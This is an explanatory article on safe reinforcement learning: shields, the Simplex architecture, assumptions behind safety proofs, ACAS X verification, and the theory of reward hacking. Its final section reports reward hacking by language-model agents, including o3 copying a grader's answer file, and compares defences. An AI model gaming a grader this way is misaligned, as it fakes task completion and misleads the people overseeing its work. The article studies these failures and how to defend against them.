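Pranger and Könighofer's MiniGridSafe is a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters. The software automatically translates each world into a formal model, and their tool TempestPy computes the risk of every action once, before training. On a slippery cliff above lava, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping, and the shields used risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Both shielded agents earned a high reward early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent lost a point for each fall and reached a reasonable reward, but kept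 falling in throughout training. In the other world, the agent had to avoid an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. With a zero-risk shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, give exact averages for tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings:

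| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Several smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The theory predicts the zeros when the model matches the simulator, and in MiniGridSafe the two match by construction. The zeros show that the software works, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on a real drone. The effect on learning is more informative because no theorem guarantees it. A shield can also hinder learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help a learner understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy.

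### Limits of scale

The number of states in a model grows quickly as agents are added. One drone on a grid of 13 by 8 squares has 104 possible positions, but ten drones have 104¹⁰ joint positions, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle billions of states, far too few for ten drones. TempestPy handles far fewer because it lists every state individually, and its developers say this limits it to small state spaces.

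The time needed to compute a shield depends less on the number of states than on what the machine can observe. Heck and colleagues computed the basic risk values for a drone model with 87,000 states in under a second, but their drone could always observe its position. When a machine can't, the shield has to track every set of states the machine might be in, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. For a maze with hidden traps, Carr and colleagues needed 18 seconds to compute a shield with 65 states, ten minutes with 101, and an hour and three quarters with 257. With 401 states, the computation had not finished after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

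Carr and colleagues then split the maze into quadrants, computed a shield for each, and allowed only actions that every relevant shield accepted. This took 27 minutes for the 401-state maze. They chose the split by hand to suit the layout, and a task without such a structure may be harder to divide.

### The Simplex architecture

Goodall and Belardinelli trace shielding to the Simplex architecture in control engineering. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's original purpose as testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and updating them while the machines run. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The Revel system has the same structure, since it let a neural network act only while a verified program could still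 take over.

Lui Sha, who developed the idea, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". He illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast, unverified sorting program is allowed to rearrange a list but not to change its items, and a checker then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

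A machine's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The monitor therefore checks only whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller should stay within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years.

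Sha says engineers must verify that the complex part of such a system cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works despite the faults the design allows for. A shield needs the same protection from the learner it restricts.

The two methods differ mainly in how they decide that a state is safe. A computed shield accepts a state if any sequence of actions could keep the machine safe, while Simplex accepts it only if one particular backup controller could. For the drone, a backup that always flies north is safe from the same nine squares that the shield accepts, so Simplex restricts the learner no more than the shield does. A worse backup would restrict it more. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by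 giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and choosing between them as conditions change. They have to certify the switching too, because switching between stable controllers can itself cause instability. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

### What the learner still decides

In square 1A the drone may fly north or east, and only its reward determines which it learns to do. If that reward is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, the shield will not correct it. A safety specification also does not make the drone deliver its package. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep delivery possible by forbidding the drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but the reward must still favour arriving.

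The reward also affects how much of the permitted risk the learner uses. In the windy-grid test, the unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With a 3% or 5% limit, it still flew between them, only slightly further from the walls. Heck and colleagues compared two agents on another drone-delivery task, one trained only for reward and one trained to prefer safe choices. With shields that limited the total risk to 20%, the reward-only agent's risk of failure was 20%, and the safety-trained agent's was about 1%.

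## The assumptions the designer supplies

A shield's risk limit, like the braking proof, is a fact about a model. To carry it over to a real machine, the designer has to supply five things that the mathematics takes as given. For the braking car they are:

| Assumption | What it means for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Specification | "Safe" means that the car never passes through the wall |
| Environment model | The brakes slow the car by 8 m/s², and the wall stays where it is |
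| Sensor accuracy | The measured speed and distance are the true ones |
| Behaviour of each primitive | "Accelerate" and "brake" change the car's speed and do nothing else |
| Enforcing code | The test runs at least every tenth of a second, and the learner cannot change it |

Training cannot make any of these five assumptions true. Each has failed in documented cases, and the easiest to follow is a wrong number in the braking car's environment model.

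### A wet road and a wrong reading

At 20 m/s, the braking test lets the car accelerate when the wall is 27.51 metres away. Suppose the road is wet, so the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 8. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second, which brings it to 20.2 m/s at 25.5 metres from the wall. The test now fails and the program brakes as hard as it can, but stopping would take 20.2²/(2 × 4), or 51 metres. The car reaches the wall at

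$$\sqrt{20.2^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 25.5} \approx 14.3 \text{ m/s}$$

which is about 51 km/h. The program broke no rule, since it accelerated only when the test allowed it and braked as soon as the test failed. The last burst of acceleration also made little difference, because a car that braked from 27.51 metres would still have hit the wall at 13.4 m/s. The wrong number did its damage earlier, by letting the car come within 50 metres of the wall at that speed.

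If the designer writes 4 into the test instead of 8, the required distance at 20 m/s rises to 53 metres. The car is then safe on both roads, but on a dry one it has to start slowing almost twice as far from the wall as necessary. This gives designers a reason to pick an optimistic number, and the proof holds whichever number they pick.

A sensor error can cause a crash even on a dry road. If the distance sensor reads one metre too long, the car accelerates at a true distance of 26.51 metres and hits the wall at 4 m/s. A designer who knows the largest possible error can subtract it from every reading. This allows for small errors in measuring the right object, but it would not have helped at Thule, where the radar picked up a real echo from the moon.

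### Components that do more than their names suggest

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search whose hypothesis space was a set of circuit configurations. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. An evolutionary algorithm varied the connections between the components and kept the versions with the best output. One successful design was a radio receiver that picked up a signal from nearby computers instead of generating one.

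The search never left its hypothesis space, because the receiver was a permitted arrangement of permitted parts. In a circuit diagram, a wire only joins two components, but a real wire can also act as an aerial. Bird and Layzell note that the parts were not confined to the roles the experimenters intended and responded to many kinds of stimulus. They were studying how new sensors evolve, so they saw this as an advantage, and argue that only unconstrained physical systems in real surroundings can produce novel sensors. For a designer who relies on a list of permitted parts, the same finding is a warning. The problem would not have appeared in a simulation unless someone had thought to model the computers in the room.

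Inspecting the circuits did not help much either. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the designs that followed the rules were often impossible to understand in later analysis.

Transistors are an extreme case, because primitives in a programming language are usually defined much more precisely. But the problem still arises when a primitive acts on the physical world or needs a person's cooperation to work.

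### Sixteen advisories for pilots

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, can choose from only a small set of advisories. The version that researchers analysed could give a pilot one of 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or report that no action was needed. It never asks a pilot to turn. The advisories come mainly from a large table, which the developers computed by optimising a Markov decision process with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

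Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table against proved safety conditions. Their specification forbids the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it stays clear, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They then checked all 648,591,384,375 points in the table, counting a point as a counterexample if its advisory failed the proved condition while another available advisory passed.

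They found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points) for a pilot who takes three seconds to react, and 15.6 billion (2.4%) for one who reacts at once. These percentages are not accident rates, partly because the developers spaced the points more closely in dangerous configurations. The remaining 97.7% are not all safe, because they include points where no advisory meets the condition. Many of the counterexamples are harmless, because the condition requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas the real system can change its advice a few seconds later.

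*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore allowed for a later correction. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. The lowest and highest counts assume the same reaction times and differ only in how sharply the pilot might manoeuvre, which changed the count by a factor of 28. In a further 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory passed.

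In one of the 2015 counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who levels off immediately climbs only about another 155 feet, and about 22 seconds later the intruder passes with 67 feet of separation. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began correcting. Their own simulations had independently exposed very similar behaviour, so finding this fault did not require a proof.

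In another case, the limited vocabulary of advisories makes a poor first choice impossible to correct. The aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's first advisory is to maintain the descent. No later advisory can require a descent faster than 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder still catches up. An initial instruction to climb would have avoided the conflict.

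An advisory also does nothing unless the pilot follows it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after the older system, TCAS, and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof about the advisory "climb" covers only flights on which the pilot climbs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that the ACAS X proofs depend on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

The analyses of 2015 and 2016 also assume perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) no longer assumes a passive intruder. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot decides independently and may interfere out of confusion. Such a model still needs a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no advisory is safe against an aircraft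 that can move arbitrarily fast.

### Bugs around verified code

A guarantee's trusted base is the code, hardware and written assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems are software that coordinates several computers. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, many of them serious, including some that crashed servers.

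That count can mislead without its context, as Faria (2017) pointed out by quoting more of the paper in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none in the verified protocols. All the bugs were at the boundary between verified and other components: in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to its operating system.

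MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of teaching notes on the paper, explains how this can happen. The verified program relies on an unverified operating system to send its network messages, and its developers may make a false assumption about that operating system. The specification may also guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether the program carries out a request at most once.

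These results support Paulson's observation that bugs do not turn up in the verified parts of verified systems. The places to look for bugs in a restricted controller are therefore the code that turns sensor readings into the state the shield uses and the code that carries the approved action to the motors. A short program in a DSL needs both, plus an interpreter. Restricting the learner does not shrink any of this code, or the trusted code around agents built on language models.

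### Shields that learn the model

A designer who is unsure of a model can estimate it from data, but a simple estimate can be dangerous. Suppose the designer in the drone example does not know how often gusts come and observes 20 moves. The true rate is 10%, so there is a 12% chance of seeing no gusts. The designer would then estimate the rate as zero, and a shield using that estimate would let the drone fly east from 3B. The true risk of that move is 9%, above the 2% threshold.

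Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a range for each probability and plan for the worst value in it. If n observations include no gusts, the top of the range is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

where τ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. With n = 20 and τ = 0.05, the top of the range is 16.8%. The shield now blocks the move from 3B. It also blocks flying east from 2A, which is actually within the threshold. After 1,000 observations with 100 gusts, the top of the range would be about 12%, and the shield would allow the move from 2A again. (The full method uses a smaller τ for each transition, so that all the ranges are likely to be right at once.)

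The tests covered two variants each of three tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety at small and moderate sample sizes, even while their learners earned high rewards. The cautious shields met that level whenever the method could build one, but with very few samples it sometimes could not.

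The method still needs a correct simulator that can sample every action in every state. The designer must also state either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. No number of calm flights can prove that gusts never happen, so the guarantee may not cover a gust rarer than the stated minimum.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not use such a simulator. Their learner gathers data as it acts, and by default the software recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer still has to know which transitions are possible. A cautious shield can block actions that would supply missing data, so at 5% of steps the learner picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. It can therefore violate the specification while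 it learns.

On a task that involved flying near a gravity well, the final policy failed in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99% without a shield. On an aircraft-avoidance task it failed in 8.3%, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The learner had found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data on it. Less familiar routes then looked riskier because their uncertainty ranges were wider, so the shield kept the aircraft on the mediocre one.

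The designer also chooses the shield's look-ahead, which can matter more than the quality of the estimates. In another task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping. With a look-ahead of 75 steps, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, it never failed.

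*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* addresses the wet road more directly. One of its models is a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield assumes only the braking that the measurements so far guarantee. For the car, if φ is zero and θ could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the guaranteed braking is 4 m/s² and the test requires 53 metres. As measurements on a dry road raise the lower bound on θ towards 1, the required distance falls towards 27.5 metres.

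The designer has to supply the linear formula and the size of the measurement noise. The formula treats θ and φ as constants, and the software replaces a bound only with a tighter one. A car that learned its braking on a dry road would therefore keep the dry-road figure on a wet stretch and could crash as before. The version for a quantity that varies with position needs a limit on how quickly that quantity can change.

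### Repairing a broken specification

The methods above adjust numbers within a fixed description of the world. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, change the description when events contradict it. Their main example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. A shield can satisfy both rules only if high water and methane never occur together, so the original specification assumes they never do.

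Their system, RepairRL, works in three steps:

1. A monitor compares events with the written assumptions, and pauses the agent if one is violated.
2. A learning program weakens the violated assumption until it fits what happened.
3. If no controller can meet the safety rules under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the rules as well, and the software computes a new shield.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. In tests where high water and methane occurred together, a fixed controller built from the original specification never satisfied the repaired rules, while RepairRL satisfied them in every run. RepairRL also succeeded in every run of Seaquest, an Atari submarine game in which the researchers made the oxygen run out faster than the specification assumed. Two learners trained with safety constraints but no shield also never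 ran out of oxygen, though they earned only a little over a third of RepairRL's reward.

The perfect score for the mine means only that the repaired rules were satisfied, and those rules allow the water to keep rising if methane persists. Georgescu and colleagues therefore added a requirement that high water must eventually clear. No controller could guarantee that without a further assumption that the methane keeps going away for at least two steps at a time. The synthesis tool showed that this assumption was needed, but only a mining engineer could say whether it is true.

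RepairRL also depends on accurate sensors and on a description of the world as a finite set of states, which is hard to produce for continuous motion. It reacts only after an assumption has failed and then needs time to compute the repair, a delay that may be acceptable for a pump but not for the braking car.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries often present their assumptions in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing assurance method for machine learning to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. A separate verification team writes a test plan that the developers do not see. If any stage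 fails, the project may return to an earlier one.

Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal in 60.2%, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, and collided in 7.6%. The verification team got similar results from 500 random trials, then ran 250 more in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. Its success rate fell to 57.6%, and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Because it failed two of the three requirements, Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage.

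The targeted tests were the most useful part, because the developers' own result was weaker than it looked. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the teams compared it with an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.9.

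The printed formal specification also mistakenly swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and to reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported results make sense, so the error may affect only the printed version, but a model checker would have accepted the swapped formulas.

AMLAS-RL assumes the system's overall safety requirements are correct and leaves the wider safety process to justify them. Its example also assumes the simulator perfectly reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, where that assumption will no longer hold.

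### Whether it helps to write the assumptions down

Georgescu and colleagues argue that hidden assumptions make it hard to find out why a shield prevents a machine from finishing its task. The ACAS X work supports this argument. Its formulas treat the pilot's delay and acceleration as symbols, so Jeannin and colleagues could repeat the comparison for 16 combinations of values without a new proof. Other researchers could also see that the next assumption to remove was that the intruder flies straight. The braking figure of 8 m/s² is even easier to check, because anyone with the car and a wet road can measure it. A neural network trained only on dry roads may depend on the same figure without anyone knowing.

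But monitoring a written assumption prevents an accident only if the machine detects the problem while it still has a safe option. Suppose the braking car compares its actual deceleration with the assumed 8 m/s². On the wet road, its first hard braking reveals the true figure immediately, but by then the car is too close to the wall to stop. A brief brake test farther from the wall would have prevented the crash, so the designer has to plan when to check an assumption as well as what to check.

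A written list of assumptions can also give false confidence, because it contains only what somebody thought of. An engineer listing the assumptions behind the oscillator experiment would probably have included the supply voltage and the quality of the components, but not the absence of computers in the room. Testing in varied surroundings could have revealed that dependence even if nobody had thought of it.

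Stating assumptions improves safety much more when it leads to measurements than when it only produces documentation. It is most useful when each assumption comes with a way to measure it, a value at which it fails, and a safe action for the machine to take at that value. The car's braking figure can meet all three conditions, but the assumption that the specification matches what the designer wants meets none of them, because no sensor can measure it.

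## Reward hacking inside a limited set of policies

A reward function is also a written statement of what the designer wants, and no sensor can check it either. The delivery cart's designer wanted an intact cart at the loading bay, but wrote a reward that favoured the staircase. The proxy reward is the one a learner trains on, and the true reward is the one that would express what the designer wants. Supporters of small hypothesis spaces can cite a theorem that any useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be hacked unless the set of policies is limited. The theorem is correct but helps a designer less than it appears to.

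### A robot with three rooms

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In words, some switch between allowed policies raises one return and lowers the other. If there is no such switch, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never reduce the true return.

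Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same return, so a learner gets no guidance from it. An equivalent reward ranks all the policies the same way the true reward does, so the designer might as well have written the true one. A designer would like a proxy between these two, simpler than the true reward but still safe.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies. Each room is worth 1 point to the owner, but suppose the proxy pays only for the attic. The result depends on which policies the designer allows:

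| Allowed policies | Hackable? | What the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | Yes | Any policy that includes the attic, with a true value of 1 to 3 |
| Nothing; attic; attic and bedroom; all three rooms | No | Any policy that includes the attic, with a true value of 1 to 3 |
| Attic; bedroom and kitchen | Yes | The attic (true value 1) over the other two rooms (true value 2) |

With all eight policies available, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point of proxy return but loses a point of true return. In the set of four, each policy adds a room to the one before, so any change that raises the proxy return also raises the true return. The robot may still stop after the attic, because the proxy gives no reward for the other rooms. In the set of two, the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

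Removing policies can't make a safe proxy hackable, because hacking requires a pair of policies and removal creates no new pairs. But it can rule out good outcomes. A robot restricted to the last two policies can never clean the whole house, which it might still do with all eight.

### What the theorem about finite sets guarantees

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite until two policies whose returns originally differed tie for the first time. No pair of policies has swapped places yet, so the reward at that point is the unhackable proxy.

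*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) closes a small gap in this theorem. The set must contain at least three policies that differ in more than one direction, because otherwise the first tie makes all the policies tie at once. The set containing only "attic" and "bedroom and kitchen" does not meet this condition. Its only safe proxies are a constant reward and one that ranks the two policies correctly.

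Even with the correction, the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer chose. The proof does not help the designer find a safe proxy because it starts from the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy cannot write down.

When the robot can use all eight policies and no reward is negative, a proxy is safe exactly when no room's reward is greater than the other two combined. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is therefore safe, but one that rewards only the attic is not. If the designer divides a fixed number of points among the rooms at random, with every split equally likely, the proxy is safe a quarter of the time.

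The test also depends on the rooms' true values. Skalse and colleagues consider a proxy that assigns a value of 1 to every room. This proxy is safe if the true values are 2 for the kitchen and 1 and 1.5 for the other two rooms. It is hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

### Why a continuous set is always hackable

A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these counts, weighted by the rewards:

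$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F is the visit count, so the return is linear in the counts. For the robot, the list of rooms corresponds to the visit counts.

A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen was safe for the eight all-or-nothing policies, but it is not safe if the robot can clean each room with some probability. Lowering the attic's probability by 0.1 and raising the kitchen's by 0.2 raises the true return by 0.1 and lowers the proxy return by 0.1. Because both returns are linear in these probabilities, the same change has the same effect from any starting point, and a change a thousand times smaller still moves the two returns in opposite directions. Confining the robot to a tiny region of policies therefore doesn't help if it can still move in every direction within that region.

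The general proof uses the same idea. In the space of visit counts, policies with equal return lie on a flat sheet. If the proxy's sheet and the true reward's sheet cross at some policy, policies in a wedge between them have a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other. An open set has room to move in every direction around each of its policies, so it always includes policies in that wedge. The wedge is absent only if the two sheets coincide, and then the rewards rank all policies either identically or in exactly opposite order. Therefore, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of rewards is hackable on any set that contains an open set.

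This result applies to the usual neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Skalse and colleagues show that it also applies to two narrower sets that might seem safer: policies whose return is close to the best possible, and policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

The argument also applies to masks and shields. A network behind a mask can still mix the allowed actions in any proportion, so hacking remains possible unless the proxy and the true reward rank the remaining policies in the same order. Sometimes they do. For example, if the cart's true reward differs from its proxy only in the penalty for a fall, then once the mask removes "left" in square 1, no remaining controller falls and the two rewards score all of them the same. The mask prevents hacking here because its designer knew which behaviour the proxy scored wrongly.

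### Programs with adjustable numbers

Most programs in a DSL contain constants. One learned condition in *Scheduling That Speaks* has six, including a weight of −1.84 on how much operation times vary, and the search could have chosen any real number for each. It is not obvious which theorem applies to a grammar that allows real-valued constants.

If the world has finitely many states and actions and the program never acts at random, the set is finite after all. For the cart, "if the square number is at least 2.3" means the same as "at least 3". But finite sets differ greatly in how much error they tolerate. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy correctly pays 1 each for the attic and bedroom, and the designer has to choose the kitchen's payment:

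| How the robot may clean each room | Safe payments for the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Fully or not at all | 0 to 2 |
| With a probability in steps of 10% | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| With a probability in steps of 1% | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| With any probability | Exactly 1 |

The first three sets are all finite, so a safe proxy exists for each, but the margin for error shrinks as the steps get finer. Rounding a program's constants to two decimal places would make a grammar technically finite but might add almost no margin for error.

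Neither theorem covers a program that outputs probabilities. If the program has six constants and the world has 1,000 states and two actions, its policies form a six-dimensional surface in a 1,000-dimensional space. That set is infinite but contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of such sets, one with a safe proxy and one without.

In an invented example, policies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and a proxy gives them 2, 1 and 1. If the set of allowed policies contains A and every blend of B and C, the proxy is safe, because it scores all the blends equally and below A. If the set instead contains every blend of A with B and every blend of A with C, the proxy is unsafe, because it can prefer a worse policy. It scores a blend of 40% A and 60% C at 1.4, above a blend of 10% A and 90% B at 1.1, although their true values are 0.8 and 1.1. On this second set,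 only constant proxies and proxies equivalent to the true values are safe. Both sets consist of a few straight lines, and it would be hard to tell from a grammar which kind of set it produces.

These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not formally cover a racing car with continuous sensor readings. A simpler argument suggests that its programs are no safer. If both returns change smoothly with the program's constants, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other, unless both always rise fastest in exactly the same direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this reasoning to re-prove the theorem about open sets. The TORCS grammar fixes the form of the program but leaves several constants free in every PID controller.

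### When the model is wrong instead of the reward

An error in the environment model can reverse the ranking of two policies in the same way, even with a perfect reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it favours one policy while the real world favours another. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the learner looks about h steps ahead, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states. Then the model and the world cannot each prefer a different policy by more than

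$$h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}$$

With a 1% error, this is 1 point out of a possible 11 over a horizon of 11 steps, and almost 50 out of 100 over a horizon of 100 steps.

The bound holds for every set of policies, however small, and it is tight because a world with two states and two policies reaches it. Limiting the policies therefore cannot improve the general guarantee, although a particular set may do better. A designer can improve the guarantee by making the model more accurate or planning over a shorter period.

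### How often hacking happens

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability strict, arguably too strict. A pair of rewards is hackable if any single switch between policies raises one reward and lowers the other, even if training would never make that switch. A dishwashing robot's reward is therefore hackable if the robot could solve climate change instead of washing the dishes, although it is unlikely to discover how.

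Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how optimising a proxy reward more strongly affects the true return. They generated grid worlds, trees and random environments, paired each true reward with proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, and ran about 30,000 experiments. In 19.3% of them, the true return rose at first and then fell as the learner optimised the proxy harder. They also derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. The rule limits how hard the learner searches rather than which policies it can find.

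Other researchers weaken the guarantee or change the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) guarantees only that the best policy under the repaired proxy is no worse than a chosen reference policy, and it leaves other policies unranked. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the learner against the worst reward that is sufficiently correlated with the proxy. Neither approach needs a small hypothesis space, but the designer has to choose the reference policy or the required degree of correlation.

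Reward hacking can be severe even in a small world. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", so it has only eight deterministic controllers. The agent starts in a waiting state, passes through a middle state where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal where it gains M points and is sent back to the start.

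Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. A round trip then takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step. Now suppose the designer uses a proxy reward that gives 2 points for reaching the middle state, to encourage progress. A round trip earns 22 points on this proxy, or about 1.3 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 2 per step. The controller that scores best on the proxy therefore stays there forever and loses 1 point of true reward per step, the worst possible result in this world.

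### Limiting the actions in practice

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the best-known early experiments on how a learner's abilities affect reward hacking. The experiments used nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine led to a lower true reward, mostly as the neural networks got larger, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the main traffic moving quickly and left the car's passengers stuck.

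In one test, they limited the actions directly by rounding each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. They varied the step while keeping the network the same size. With finer steps, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. This is what we would expect from the cleaning robot's shrinking margins, but it is one test on one kind of task.

The COVID task shows why a short list of actions may not be enough. Each day the controller could only tighten restrictions, relax them or leave them alone. The proxy counted harm to health and the economy but not political damage. Larger networks learned to tighten early, before the public could see signs of infection, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular. The problem was the timing of ordinary actions, and three actions allow about 10⁹⁵ different sequences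 over a run of 200 days.

Whether this controller went wrong depends on the researchers' choice of true reward, since a public-health official might prefer early restrictions. The judgment also depends on that choice in the insulin task, where larger networks lowered the medical risk further but cost the patient more. The traffic failures are much less open to dispute.

More recent experiments mostly test agents built on language models, which can run code and edit files. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50 MB log. It listed the task folder's contents, found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of about eight.

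Thaman then tried four defences, separately and together:

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Less file access | 4.1% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| A protected, stricter grader | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Of these defences, reducing file access is the closest to a limited action vocabulary. When the agent could see only the task's inputs, an output folder and a scratch folder, o3 solved the log task honestly. This restriction alone removed a little over a third of the exploits. Much of the remaining improvement came from making the grader harder to exploit, which improves the proxy itself. The success rate was almost unchanged, at 82.8% with all four defences and 83.2% without them.

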